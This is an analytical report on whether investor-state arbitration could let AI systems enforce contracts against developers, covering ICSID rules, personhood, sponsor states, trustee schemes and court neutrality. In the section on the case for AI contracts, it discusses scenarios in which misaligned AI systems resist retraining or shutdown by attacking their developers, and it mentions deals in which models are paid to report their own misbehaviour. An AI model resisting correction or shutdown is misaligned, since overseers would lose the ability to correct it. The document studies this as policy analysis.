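# Where investor-state arbitration fails as a model for disputes between humans and AI systems

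## How does investor-state arbitration work, and why might it suit disputes between humans and AI systems?

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a government before privately appointed arbitrators instead of that government's own courts. The right to do this usually comes from a treaty between the host state, where the investment is, and the investor's home state. Sykes (2019), in *The Economic Structure of International Investment Agreements*, counted more than 2,300 two-country investment treaties in force and over 300 wider economic agreements that contain similar promises. The best-known venue is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body created by a 1965 treaty. The law firm Aceris Law puts ICSID's caseload at 1,085 arbitrations and conciliations by the end of 2025, 63 of them new that year.

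The procedure is relevant to AI because some lawyers and safety researchers want humans to be able to make binding deals with AI systems. They hope that a system with something to gain from trade will have less reason to fight. Binding deals need a judge whom both sides can trust, and the obvious judges are all human. Foreign investors had a similar complaint about the courts of the countries where they invested, and governments responded by setting up a working system of arbitration. In this report, an AI party is an AI system that makes or enforces a contract in its own interest, whether or not the law treats it as a person. The controller is the company or government that runs the AI party's hardware, and its role is roughly that of the host state in investor-state arbitration.

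### What goes wrong once the mine is open

A company that wants to dig a mine or build a power plant is in its strongest bargaining position before it has spent anything. It can ask for a low tax rate and a long licence, and a government that wants the plant will often agree. Once the plant is built, the company cannot move it, just as, in Sykes's example, the owner of a waterworks cannot move it to another city. After a company has paid to develop an oilfield, the government can seize the field, tax it until it loses money, or pass a regulation that costs the company as much as the tax would have. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise even when the government is honest, because officials can mean a promise when they make it and find years later that breaking it has become the better policy.

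Investors anticipate this and demand a higher return. In a simple case from Sykes, an investor needs a total return of R and expects that, with probability p, the state will take a share α of whatever the project earns. The project must then earn Y, where (1 − αp)Y = R. If αp is one half, Y is twice R, so a mine that would have gone ahead with expected earnings of $100 million now needs $200 million. On average the state gains nothing from its power to take a share, because the amount it can expect to take equals the extra return the investor demanded. And many projects can't earn double, so nobody builds them. A government in this position therefore has a selfish reason to limit its own power to take.

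A government's own legal system is a poor way to hold it to its promises to foreign investors. Domestic judges may favour locals over foreigners, and an appeal helps only if the appeal court is better. The investor can negotiate a contract that sends disputes to outside arbitrators, but the government can break that contract as easily as any other, and for a small investment the negotiation may cost more than it is worth. Sykes argues that treaties help because they supply ready-made terms, and because abandoning a treaty damages a government's reputation more than breaching one contract.

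### One claim, from treaty to payment

ICSID's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* requires written consent from both sides to a dispute, so joining ICSID does not by itself commit a government to arbitrate. The state typically consents in advance by signing an investment treaty that offers arbitration to investors from the other country, and the investor usually consents by filing a claim. Once both have consented, neither can withdraw its consent alone. The claimant must be a national of another member state. A person who also holds the host state's nationality cannot use the procedure, but a locally registered company can if foreigners control it and both sides have agreed to treat it as foreign.

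Suppose a host state cancels the licence of a foreign-owned power plant. The owner sends a request for arbitration to ICSID's Secretary-General, who registers it unless the dispute is plainly outside the centre's jurisdiction. Registration takes three weeks on average, according to ICSID's *Overview of an Arbitration*. Under the convention, the owner's home state now may not press the claim itself unless the host state later disobeys the award, though it may use informal diplomacy to encourage a settlement. Investors generally prefer this arrangement because their own governments may drop a claim for diplomatic reasons, and a dispute between two states can end with only a promise of better conduct, leaving the investor without compensation.

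Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the tribunal has three members. Each side appoints one, and the two sides together choose the third, who presides. If a government stalls by appointing nobody, either side can, after 90 days, ask the chairman of ICSID's governing council, who is the president of the World Bank, to fill the empty seats. The chairman may not choose nationals of the government's country or the investor's. A majority of the arbitrators must also come from other countries, unless the two sides have jointly agreed on every member. If the government stays away from the hearings, the tribunal may go on without it after a grace period, but may not treat its absence as an admission of the investor's claims.

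The tribunal decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction. It can call for documents, visit the site, hear counterclaims from the state, and recommend interim measures to protect either side's rights. It applies the law the parties chose or, if they chose none, the host state's law and the relevant international law. It decides by majority and issues a written award that gives its reasons.

An award binds both sides, and neither can appeal it. The loser can ask a new three-person committee to annul it, but only on five grounds: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, a corrupt arbitrator, a serious breach of basic procedure, or a failure to give reasons. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for annulment.

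The award is valuable because the investor can try to collect it from the host state's money in other countries. Every ICSID member state must treat the sum awarded like a final judgment of its own courts, and UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, explains that domestic courts cannot review the award at all. ICSID advertises this as "a strong enforcement mechanism", and it is, but it has limits. The duty covers only money, so no foreign court has to order the licence restored, and national rules that protect a government's property from seizure still apply.

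Investors who arbitrate outside ICSID rely mainly on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which national courts enforce arbitral awards made in other countries, though those courts have a limited power to refuse. According to the chapter *Arbitration Before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes*, arbitration under other common sets of rules remains tied to domestic courts, while ICSID's system is separate from them.

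Some governments lose and still don't pay. Sykes thinks the main pressure to pay may ultimately come from the capital market. Disputes and awards are mostly public, so a government that ignores an award looks like a bad risk to other investors and then pays more to borrow and build. On this view, much of the tribunal's value lies in reliably informing outsiders about who broke the agreement. The system has also lost support. Economists including Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz have objected that it lets companies challenge socially useful laws. India's model treaty now requires investors to pursue domestic remedies for five years before arbitration, and Brazil's recent agreements leave disputes to the two states.

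### The case for letting AI systems make contracts

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, have made the fullest argument for contracts with AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider systems that can plan, are about as capable as people, and have somewhat different goals from their developers. The law treats such a system as the developer's property. A developer who finds that its system has the wrong goals will retrain it or switch it off, so the system has a reason to resist. Each side does better by attacking hard and early, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off in peace.

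Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AI systems a right against deletion would fix this. Such a right burdens humans and brings them nothing new, so a shrewd AI system would expect them to drop it when it became too burdensome. Contracts leave both sides better off, which gives both a reason to keep the arrangement going. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, as corporations already can, with fair legal process to back those rights.

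The goods game is a small model of how contracts work. A buyer and a seller each have 1 unit of value if they don't trade, and 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays. The question is what happens when one of them cheats.

| What the two do | Without enforcement (buyer, seller) | With enforcement (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
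| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without enforcement, a buyer who already has the goods gets 5 by keeping the money and 3 by paying. A buyer who expects no delivery also does better by not paying, getting 1 instead of 0. The seller has the same reasons not to deliver, so two sensible people end up with 1 each. With enforcement, the cheated side sues. The court makes the cheat pay roughly what the contract promised, both lose a little to legal costs, and each ends up with 2. Each side now does better by performing, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other performs and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats. In the model nobody goes to court, because the prospect of a lawsuit is enough to make both sides perform.

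In the version with AI systems, the AI supplies goods such as a new vaccine, and humans give computing time in return, which they own and which an AI system needs for nearly any goal. Salib and Goldstein then place these trades in a larger game where either side may also attack, and they accept that a pact against attacking could not itself be enforced.

The payoffs in the right-hand column depend on what Salib and Goldstein call "the neutral third party of the legal system". Their court always enforces the bargain. Suppose instead that it does so with probability q when the cheated party is an AI system, and otherwise lets the human buyer keep both goods and money. Cheating then yields 5(1 − q) + 2q on average, or 5 − 3q, against 3 for paying, so paying is the better choice only when q is above two thirds. This calculation is not Salib and Goldstein's, and their numbers are only illustrative,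 so the exact threshold means little. But a court can enforce the bargain more often than not and still fail to make the contract credible. If a court will not hear an AI system at all, q is zero and both parties are back in the middle column.

There is reason to doubt that human courts would meet this standard. In an online discussion of a scheme under which human representatives would act for AI systems, one commenter objected that an AI system would still face law that humans wrote for themselves, in courts that humans staff. It would therefore have good grounds to expect partiality whether it sued in its own name or through a representative. The commenter compared it to a litigant from one side of a national conflict who has to appear before the other side's judges. The uncertainty of litigation may matter as much as partiality. The commenter noted that litigation is uncertain even between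 humans, which is why people pay for expensive lawyers, and that an AI system would notice this too. Both the expected partiality and the uncertainty lower q.

In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked Salib whether reputation could replace courts, noting that he himself rarely sues anyone over a small purchase and that things mostly work anyway. Salib agreed that reputation does a lot in ordinary commerce, but he thought it depends on law, and that where it works alone it tends to be in small, close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. An AI system is in a worse position than a shopper, since any money in its account belongs by default to the company that owns it. Salib's point about reputation fits investor-state arbitration quite well, because reputation does much of the enforcing there too, but with a public award to draw on.

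### What nobody has yet proposed

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan to copy investor-state arbitration for AI parties, which is a little surprising given how close the fit looks. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary courts. Work on AI and arbitration has mostly considered AI systems as arbitrators. *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024) argues that the United States' Federal Arbitration Act lets two parties choose an AI arbitrator if both agree. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that such arbitration could be cheaper and faster for business disputes, then asks who would be accountable for a flawed ruling. Neither paper discusses AI systems bringing their own claims.

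The people closest to making deals with AI systems have not proposed a tribunal either. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes researchers who would offer a misaligned model money or computing time in return for honest work or evidence of its misbehaviour. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the magazine that models would be wary of such offers because developers have an incentive to trick them into confessing. One suggested remedy is an honesty policy, under which a developer would attach a credible tag to genuine offers and compensate models it had deceived during safety tests.

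Researchers have made at least one real payment under a deal with an AI system. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it favoured. The model took the deal over 75% of the time, and the researchers did pay. Offering money changed its behaviour no more than simply offering to take its objection to Fish. The researchers paid voluntarily, and if they had changed their minds, the model would have had nowhere to complain. An arbitral tribunal might give a model in that position a place to bring its claim.

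### An invented case, and what the model takes for granted

In a hypothetical case, an AI system agrees to design a drug for its developer in return for computing time worth $1 million, spread over two years, to use as it likes. The system hands over the design, but the developer refuses to provide the computing time and plans to retire the model (stop running it).

This deal has the same problem as the oilfield, because the developer has the full value of the design as soon as it arrives and the system cannot take it back. The pricing problem carries over too. An AI system that expected a one-in-two chance of getting nothing would need a promise of $2 million in computing time for a drug it would otherwise have designed for $1 million. But the developer saves more by breaking a bigger promise, which lowers the odds of payment again. Under present law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it,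 the owner may break such a promise whenever it likes.

If the contract had a clause modeled on investor-state arbitration, a dispute might go as follows. The AI system files a request and names one of three arbitrators, the developer names another, and the two sides agree on the third. The tribunal finds that the developer broke the contract and awards the system $1 million. The system then asks a court in another country where the developer keeps money to enforce the award. This scenario isn't absurd, but each step assumes something that is true of mining companies and may not be true of an AI system.

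| The model assumes | With a mining company | In the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| A home state | A government made the treaty and can step in if the host state ignores the award | No country counts the AI system as its national |
| A neutral forum | Most arbitrators come from third countries | The arbitrators are human, or are AI systems that some company built |
| Assets out of the other side's reach | The company has money abroad, and so does the host state | The developer runs the machines that hold the system and whatever it has earned |
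| One identifiable claimant | A registered company with a name and an address | Many copies may be running, or none after retirement |
| A tribunal able to judge the arguments | Experienced lawyers assess other lawyers' cases | The claimant may argue better than the tribunal can check |
| Money as an adequate remedy | Damages make up for lost profit | The system wanted computing time, and a retired model cannot spend cash |
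| A host state that stays the stronger party | The company does not outgrow the country | Later systems may outgrow their controllers |

Three of these assumptions are based on the ICSID Convention's rules on the claimant's nationality, where arbitrators come from, and the enforcement of awards of money. Amending the convention would be slow, since it requires approval by two thirds of the governing council and then ratification by every member state, but governments could also write a new treaty with different rules. The other four are mostly facts about companies and countries that the drafters in 1965 had no reason to write down, and a new treaty could not make them true of an AI system just by stating them.

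## Who stands behind an AI system that has no home state?

Before a tribunal could consider whether the developer in the drug case broke its contract, it would have to decide whether the AI system can bring a claim. Today the system cannot do so under either of the two treaties that make arbitral awards enforceable. The New York Convention excludes the system because it is not a person, and the ICSID Convention excludes it both for that reason and because it is not a national of any country.

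### Persons and nationals

Article 25, in ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, requires a dispute to be between a member state and a national of another member state, and to arise directly out of an investment. A human claimant must hold the right nationality both on the day the parties consented to arbitrate and on the day ICSID registered the request. A company or other legal person needs it only on the day of consent.

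The drug case fails this test in three ways. The AI system is neither a human nor a legal person, it has never had a nationality, and the developer is a private company rather than a state. The last problem would disappear if a government, or a state agency it had designated to ICSID, ran the hardware. Even then, a tribunal would have to decide whether a deal to design a drug counts as an investment, a term the convention does not define.

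The New York Convention has no nationality test. Article I(1), in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, covers awards that arise from differences between "persons, whether physical or legal". A stateless woman, whom no country recognises as its national, cannot use ICSID, and no government can take up her case. But she is a physical person, so if she wins a commercial arbitration against a company in Geneva, she can ask a court in Singapore to enforce the award against the company's money there. An AI system cannot do this because it is neither a physical nor a legal person. A government could help her by granting her citizenship, but it would have to make the AI system a legal person before citizenship meant anything.

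Suppose one country gave AI systems the legal capacity to arbitrate, and a system won an award against its developer. Under Article V(1)(a) of the New York Convention, a court in another country may still refuse to enforce the award if the developer proves that a party to the arbitration agreement lacked legal capacity "under the law applicable to them". For a company, courts usually look to the law of the country that registered it, and for a human, to the law of her nationality or residence. If an AI system has none of these, the judge has to choose which country's law applies. A judge who chose the law of the developer's country would find that the system was the developer's property and refuse to enforce the award. A court may also refuse on its own initiative if enforcement would offend its country's public policy.

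Article VII of the convention allows a country to enforce awards more generously than the convention requires. One legislature could therefore tell its courts to enforce awards in favour of AI parties without a new treaty, although this would help only with money the developer kept in that country.

*Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) argues that English and American contract law largely settled long ago whether a machine can make a promise. Courts decide whether someone agreed to a contract by looking at their outward words and conduct, not at what went on in their mind. Linarelli compares this to the Turing test, in which a questioner judges a machine only by its typed answers, and concludes that a sufficiently capable system could be a contract party in its own right. But he accepts that contract law presupposes a person and may not be able to settle who counts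 as one. A legislature or court has to decide that, and each of these belongs to some state. An AI system's lack of personhood and its lack of a home state are therefore close to being the same problem, which is that no government has accepted responsibility for the system.

### What a home state does for an investor

A mining company's home state negotiates the treaty with the host state, so the company doesn't have to negotiate the host state's promise itself. The home state also gives the company standing, because registering there makes the company a national.

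Article 27 of the ICSID Convention lets a company's home state take up the company's claim if the host state ignores an award. Article 64, in ICSID's *Disputes Between Contracting States*, lets either government, but not the company, take an unsettled disagreement about the convention's meaning or application to the International Court of Justice, unless the two governments agree on another method.

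Fourth, a home state has a reason for restraint. Its own companies have mines and factories abroad, and if it ignores awards that foreigners win against it, other governments may ignore awards that those companies win. Article XIV of the New York Convention formalizes a version of this by letting a state rely on the convention against other members only to the extent that it has accepted the same obligations.

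This kind of restraint has always been uneven. Diggelmann (2026), in *Expropriation and International Law*, explains that nineteenth-century colonial powers saw little need for legal protection of their citizens' property abroad because they felt strong enough to protect it themselves. Latin American governments argued that foreigners should get the same treatment as locals and no better. Some contracts included a Calvo clause, named after the Argentine diplomat Carlos Calvo, in which a foreigner gave up the right to call on his own government for protection. Mexico's 1917 constitution allowed the state to demand such a promise from foreigners who wanted to own land. If an AI system did find a government to back it, a developer with more bargaining power could ask the system to accept a similar clause.

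A government may honour an award to avoid putting its own investors abroad at risk, but this restraint does not yet help AI parties. No government has AI parties of its own whose earnings are under another government's control, so ignoring an award in an AI system's favour puts none at risk. This could change if AI systems from many countries came to run on hardware in many others. But those governments would probably be protecting the companies that own the systems, whose interests differ from the systems' own.

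### Do investors still need their home states?

Defenders of investment treaties might object that home states matter much less than this suggests. The founders of ICSID wanted to move investment disputes out of diplomacy and into law. A company can now bring its own claim without involving its government, so smaller countries no longer face pressure from Washington or London whenever a foreign company complains. If the system works this way, an AI party with access to a tribunal could do without a home state once the treaty was in place.

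Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen (2018), in *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development*, tested whether arbitration keeps diplomats out of investment disputes. They searched the US State Department cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011 for disputes between American investors and governments of developing countries. They found 219 in 73 countries, all of which began in 1996 or later. They counted American intervention as serious if officials explicitly linked the dispute to trade, aid or other benefits, discussed it with the head of state, or raised it on an official visit.

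If treaties had replaced diplomacy, serious intervention should have been rarer where the investor could arbitrate under a US treaty. It happened in 30% of the 135 disputes without a treaty and 29% of the 84 disputes with one. The researchers then adjusted for the size and growth of the economy, general investment risk, and whether the dispute involved a contract or an earlier case in the local courts. For a typical dispute with neither a contract nor a local case, the predicted chance of serious intervention was 12% without a treaty and 15% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The results are hard to reconcile with treaties lowering that chance by more than seven percentage points.

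Occidental Petroleum used both routes in its dispute with Ecuador. When Ecuador threatened to cancel the company's oil contract in 2004, Occidental asked the US embassy for help. By the end of the next day, the ambassador had raised the matter with Ecuador's president and four ministers. Ecuador cancelled the contract in 2006, and the United States suspended trade talks the following day. Occidental also won $1.8 billion at ICSID, though an annulment committee later reduced the award to $1 billion.

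The study relies on leaked cables that, by some estimates, are only about 5% of what the State Department wrote in the period. It covers one unusually powerful home state, and it measures intervention in disputes generally rather than help in collecting unpaid awards. It also gives the objection some support. The United States did not intervene seriously in about 70% of the disputes, and its officials made an explicit link to trade in only seven of the 219. Still, a host state could never be sure in advance which disputes the ambassador would take to its president, whereas a developer that breaks its promise to an AI system faces no such risk.

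### Governments can cancel the treaty

Even an investor whose government never intervenes depends on that government to keep the treaty in force. In the 2018 Achmea case, the European Union's highest court ruled that arbitration clauses in investment treaties between EU members conflict with EU law. The *Agreement for the Termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2020) then ended many treaties among 23 member states.

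Many investment treaties contain a sunset clause, which continues to protect existing investments for a period after the treaty ends. The clause is meant to prevent the hold-up problem, in which a government attracts a mine with a treaty and cancels the treaty once the mine is open. The 23 governments cancelled the sunset clauses along with the treaties, as well as those left over from treaties that had already ended. They agreed that the old arbitration clauses could not support any case begun on or after 6 March 2018, the date of the Achmea judgment and more than two years before they signed. A government already in court over an award under one of these treaties had to ask the judge not to enforce the award, even outside the EU.

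No investor signed the *Agreement for the termination of bilateral investment treaties*. Lithuania and Portugal joined it despite misgivings. In the attached declarations, Lithuania's parliament worried that the change might harm investors' rights, and Portugal said that expectations formed under the old treaties deserved effective legal protection.

The agreement did not affect finished cases. An investor with a pending case could suspend the arbitration and seek a settlement through an impartial facilitator, or withdraw it and take the complaint to a national court. These investors also had full rights in EU courts. An AI party whose treaty ended in the same way would fall back on the law of its controller's country, which currently treats AI systems as property.

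The EU case is unusual because a court had already ruled against the clauses, but it shows that a sunset clause protects an investor only from one government acting alone. The two governments that made the promise can agree to cancel it. An AI party would therefore need a home state with a lasting reason to refuse such an agreement.

### A government as sponsor, or the developer itself

The closest substitute for a home state would be a government that chose to sponsor AI systems. It could pass a law that lets an AI system register as a legal person, much as companies do, and then sign treaties in which other governments agree to arbitrate with registered systems. On paper, this could supply everything a mining company gets from its home state. The ICSID rule on dates would help a little because, as worded, it would stop a sponsor from defeating an existing claim by withdrawing the system's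 nationality after the day of consent. But if the sponsor abolished the system's legal personality, there would be no claimant left.

In the drug case the other side would still be a private company, so the system would have to use the treaty indirectly. It could claim against the developer's government for failing to make the developer keep its contract. Investors have used treaties in roughly this way. Gertz and colleagues describe Americatel, a small American-owned telephone company in Guatemala, which lost a fifth of its capacity when the dominant operator, Telgua, disconnected it. Americatel complained that Guatemala's regulator had failed to enforce the competition rules against Telgua, and began the formal steps towards an ICSID claim against Guatemala. US trade officials also pressed its case. Guatemala's president and Telgua's owner, Carlos Slim, eventually settled the dispute by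 agreeing that Slim would buy out Americatel's interests.

An AI system would have to trust its sponsoring government for as long as the contract ran. Gertz and colleagues suspect that the US government chose which disputes to join to serve its own strategic interests, since the investor's size and lobbying budget made little difference. There is no reason to expect a sponsor of AI systems to be more selfless. It might register them to attract business for its data centres or to embarrass a rival country, and either motive could fade. The sponsor could then repeal its law alone, or agree with the other government to end the treaty.

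Having a home state can also be dangerous, because governments have sometimes seized people's property over what their country did. Diggelmann gives the example of the Versailles Treaty, which let the Allies keep and sell the property of German nationals after the First World War. After the Second, Czechoslovakia confiscated the property of Liechtenstein's nationals as if they were German, although Liechtenstein had been neutral. An AI system with a sponsor in one country and its hardware in another could lose everything in a dispute between the two governments that had nothing to do with the system.

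The developer is the one representative that already exists, meaning a person or organisation that holds contract rights or assets for an AI party. It has a nationality, can sign contracts, and can sue a customer who fails to pay for the system's work. That might be good enough for claims against outsiders, if the system trusted the developer to pass on the money. In the drug case, however, the developer would be both claimant and defendant. The ICSID Convention deals with a similar problem by barring claims by people who also hold the host state's nationality. An AI system that relied on its developer would have to trust the party most likely to cheat it, and the developer could end the arrangement at any time.

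### Named people who promise to pass the money on

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, gets around the personhood problem by keeping the AI system out of the contract. Cleo Nardo credits the core idea to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. In the drug case it would work like this:

1. The AI system names some people whom it trusts.
2. The developer signs a separate contract with each of them. Each one agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. The developer agrees to pay each one if the system does its work and if there is good evidence that it would spend the money acceptably.
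3. Each person privately promises the system to spend the payment as it asks, along with any settlement that comes from suing the developer.

The public recommendation is included because a contract needs obligations on both sides. No court would enforce the private promise. Nardo suggests sixteen candidates, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Most are US citizens, and Nardo expects that AI systems would want to add people from other countries.

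Naming a human representative for the AI system solves the threshold problem. She is a physical person, so with an arbitration clause in her contract she could win an award and enforce it abroad under the New York Convention as it stands. She also has a selfish reason to sue, so a greedy representative would take the developer to arbitration at least as readily as an honest one. Whether the developer pays depends mostly on whether she would do this, and her honesty starts to matter after she has the money.

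Dividing a claim among several people can reduce the risk that dishonesty leaves the system with nothing. Suppose one person holds the whole claim of $1 million and will keep her promise with a probability of 0.9. Once the developer has paid, the system receives $900,000 on average, with a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. If ten equally reliable people hold $100,000 each, the average is the same but the chance of getting nothing falls to one in ten billion. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Nardo. They assume that the ten people decide independently, which would stop being true if a government made such payments illegal. One commenter on the proposal suspected that any major government would find the whole approach unpalatable.

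Another commenter thought the representatives would be tempted to keep the money, and suggested that an escrow agent hold it while the representatives only judged whether the system had met the conditions. A third, a lawyer, asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting a representative or settling with her quietly. In the drug case, the developer could offer her $300,000 to drop her $1 million claim, and she would be free to accept because the contract is hers. Another commenter pointed out that the AI system cannot easily check that the contracts exist, since the developer controls what it sees.

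Nardo agreed that checking was a big problem and had no clever solution. A system that works freely on the internet would be harder to fool, because faking a video call with a named person is more difficult than faking an email from her. But humans would also find it harder to monitor such a system, and Nardo thought developers should decide how much freedom to give it based on safety rather than on making deals easier.

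Nardo also came to think that the scheme's credibility would come more from particular people's habit of keeping promises than from the legal mechanism. If so, arbitration solves the smaller part of the problem. It can make the developer pay the representative, but it cannot make the representative pay the AI system. Any of the named people could back out or die before the payment is due.

### A foundation with trustees

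A foundation would replace private promises with legal duties. Its founders would register it in some country with a charter that instructs its trustees to collect what the developer owes and spend it on purposes the AI system has chosen. Nardo places a similar idea, the chartered trust, about halfway between giving AI systems their own contract rights and relying on individuals' promises. The best option depends on whether AI systems trust courts or particular people more, and Nardo would use whichever one they say they find most convincing.

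A foundation would pass the treaty tests more easily than any AI system could. It can be a legal person with the nationality of the country that registered it, and it outlives its trustees. If a government were the controller, a foundation registered in that government's own country might still qualify under the ICSID exception for foreign-controlled local companies.

Holding the trustees to their duties is difficult because somebody has to be able to sue them. The AI system cannot, since it is not a legal person, so the charter would have to give that power to someone else, such as a second board, a charity regulator or one of Nardo's named people. That lawyer's comment on the proposal suggested that trustees put up their own assets as a bond and lose them if they betray either side. This is a good idea, but someone still has to call in the bond. However many supervisors the charter adds,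 the last will be a person or office that the system cannot sue. Even an ordinary corporation, as Linarelli notes, has to act through human agents, though American law may allow software to run a company that has no members.

The AI system would therefore have to trust the trustees, whoever supervises them, and the courts of the country where the foundation is registered. That country's legislature could dissolve the foundation or change the law that governs it. The founders could guard against this by setting up several foundations in countries that seldom act together. This protection is real but limited, since 23 European governments cancelled the treaties protecting their investors in a single agreement.

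The most practical arrangement is probably for foundations in several countries to hold the AI system's contract rights and for named people to have the power to sue the foundations' trustees. A developer could set this up now, without a new treaty or a law on AI personhood. Its main weakness is that a trustee or named person who failed the AI system would lose little beyond a bond and some reputation, while a home state that lets other governments ignore awards puts its own companies' mines and factories abroad at risk.

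## Is any court neutral between humans and AI systems?

Suppose a foundation holds the AI system's rights in the drug case and claims against the developer for the missing computing time. The people who decide the claim will all be human, and they will still know that an AI system stands to benefit. The system has to judge how much that matters before it hands over the design.

### Arbitrators, the seat and the enforcing courts

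An ordinary commercial arbitration needs impartial people in three roles. The arbitrators decide who broke the contract. The courts of one country, called the seat, supervise the arbitration and can remove a biased arbitrator or set the award aside. If the loser won't pay, the winner asks the courts of a country where the loser keeps money to enforce the award.

When a Canadian mining company has a dispute with Peru, third countries can provide the arbitrators and the courts. The arbitrators could come from Sweden, Kenya and Japan, the seat could be Geneva, and the company could enforce the award against Peru's money in Singapore. An ICSID case has no seat, so a committee hears annulment requests instead of a national court, and its members may not be nationals of Canada or Peru.

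One unfair stage can be enough to defeat a good claim. If judges in Geneva set the award aside, a court in Singapore may refuse to enforce it. The parties have less control over enforcement than over the earlier stages. They can choose the arbitrators and the seat, but the award has to be enforced wherever the loser keeps its money. An AI party could insist on arbitrators and a seat it trusted and still end up before an enforcing court it distrusted.

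### Does every court belong to one side?

The argument that no court can be neutral goes like this:

1. A judge is neutral only if she belongs to neither side of the dispute.
2. When an AI party sues, the two sides are humans and AI systems.
3. Every judge is human and applies law that humans made.
4. So no judge is neutral when an AI party sues.

Judges are human, so they have something in common with the human party in a dispute with an AI system. That is a problem only if it gives them a reason to favour that party. A Kenyan arbitrator who hears a claim against Tanzania comes from a country that could one day face a similar claim from a foreign mining company. She can still be a reasonable choice, because Kenya doesn't pay if Tanzania loses and neither party can punish her afterwards.

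Salib and Goldstein offer evidence that outsiders can get fair treatment from a legal system in which they have no say. They note that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants, although noncitizens cannot vote in many elections. Few governments tax either group so heavily that its contracts become worthless, because that would destroy the trade that made the rights worth granting. Salib and Goldstein also expect judges to follow written law, so they argue that judges won't enforce AI contracts until legislatures change the law. By the same reasoning, even a judge who dislikes AI systems will probably enforce their contracts once a statute requires it.

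Foreign companies have some protection that an AI system would lack, because humans own them and their home states may complain. Salib and Goldstein also quote, in a footnote, a historian's account of a group that trade did not protect. The Portuguese Inquisition knew that many rich merchants were secretly Jewish, and it made its victims surrender all their assets. Foreign lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. This was bad for Portugal, but the Inquisition had a lot of independence, and its church controlled about a third of the economy. The gains from trade protect outsiders only if the people who would lose the trade can restrain the court.

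The argument is weakest where it claims that the two sides are humans and AI systems. In the drug case, the defendant is one company. If a Californian developer has to pay $1 million, neither a judge in Singapore nor her government loses anything. She has about as much at stake as she would in a dispute between two foreign shipping companies.

This objection holds for the unpaid invoice, and probably for most claims about whether a developer did what it promised and how much it owes. It does not hold for a claim whose result would bind all developers. Suppose the system asked for a ruling that no developer may retire a model while the model is owed money. The judge in Singapore would have a stake, because companies there use AI models too and her government may want to be able to switch them off. A ruling that AI systems own whatever they earn would affect every country where they work. In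 claims like these, the two sides are close to being humans and AI systems, and no third country is uninvolved.

An arbitral award binds only the two parties, so a tribunal cannot formally make rules for developers in general. But other claimants read awards. If a developer made the same $1 million promise in 50,000 contracts and broke all of them, one claimant's victory would suggest that the developer owed $50 billion in total. A government whose economy depended on that developer would care a good deal about the result.

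An invented example shows the difference between these kinds of claim. Suppose the AI party has won its award, and the developer has enough money in each of four countries to pay it. Each country's courts have a 30% chance of enforcing the award. If the four decide independently, the chance that at least one enforces it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which is above the two-thirds at which paying became the better choice in the goods game. But if all four would refuse for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%, however many countries the AI party tries. An AI party can therefore have a good chance of enforcement even when each court is fairly unsympathetic, as long as the courts' reasons for refusing differ.

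### When a whole bloc refuses to enforce

Investors with awards against Spain have faced a group of countries whose courts all refuse to enforce them for the same reason. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) describes how one of these disputes arose. In 2007, Spain offered generous support for renewable energy. Operators could choose a fixed price for their electricity or a premium over the market price, set to give solar-thermal plants returns of roughly 7% to 11%. Spain cut the support in 2012 and 2013, after investors had built their plants. The new scheme aimed to give existing plants a return of about 7.4% and let the government revise the terms every six years.

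Two companies from Luxembourg and the Netherlands, together known as Antin, invested in a pair of solar-thermal plants in Granada. They brought a claim against Spain at ICSID under the Energy Charter Treaty, a treaty among many countries that protects energy investments. In 2018 the tribunal decided that Spain had broken the treaty and awarded Antin €101 million plus interest.

The EU's highest court decided the Achmea case out of concern that arbitration took disputes about EU law away from the courts responsible for interpreting it. In the Komstroy case, it applied the same reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, so an investor from one EU country cannot use that treaty to arbitrate against another EU country. In the Romatsa case, it held that awards from such arbitrations have no effect in EU law and that no court in a member state may enforce them.

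In *Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation* (2025), the European Commission told Spain not to pay Antin. It treated the award as illegal state aid, meaning a subsidy that breaks the EU's competition rules. According to EU Reporter (2025), Spain must also keep resisting attempts to enforce the award, even outside the EU, and national judges must help.

In Belgium, for example, Blasket, an American investment fund that has acquired several awards against Spain, had obtained permission to seize money that Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organisation, owed to Spain's air navigation operator. Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* reports that on 20 October 2026 a Brussels court annulled the seizure and ordered the release of €75.8 million. The judge held that the court could not authorise collection even if the ICSID Convention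 made the award enforceable. Blasket had tried to avoid EU law by claiming only in the name of a company from Jersey, which is outside the EU, but the court called this a legal fiction.

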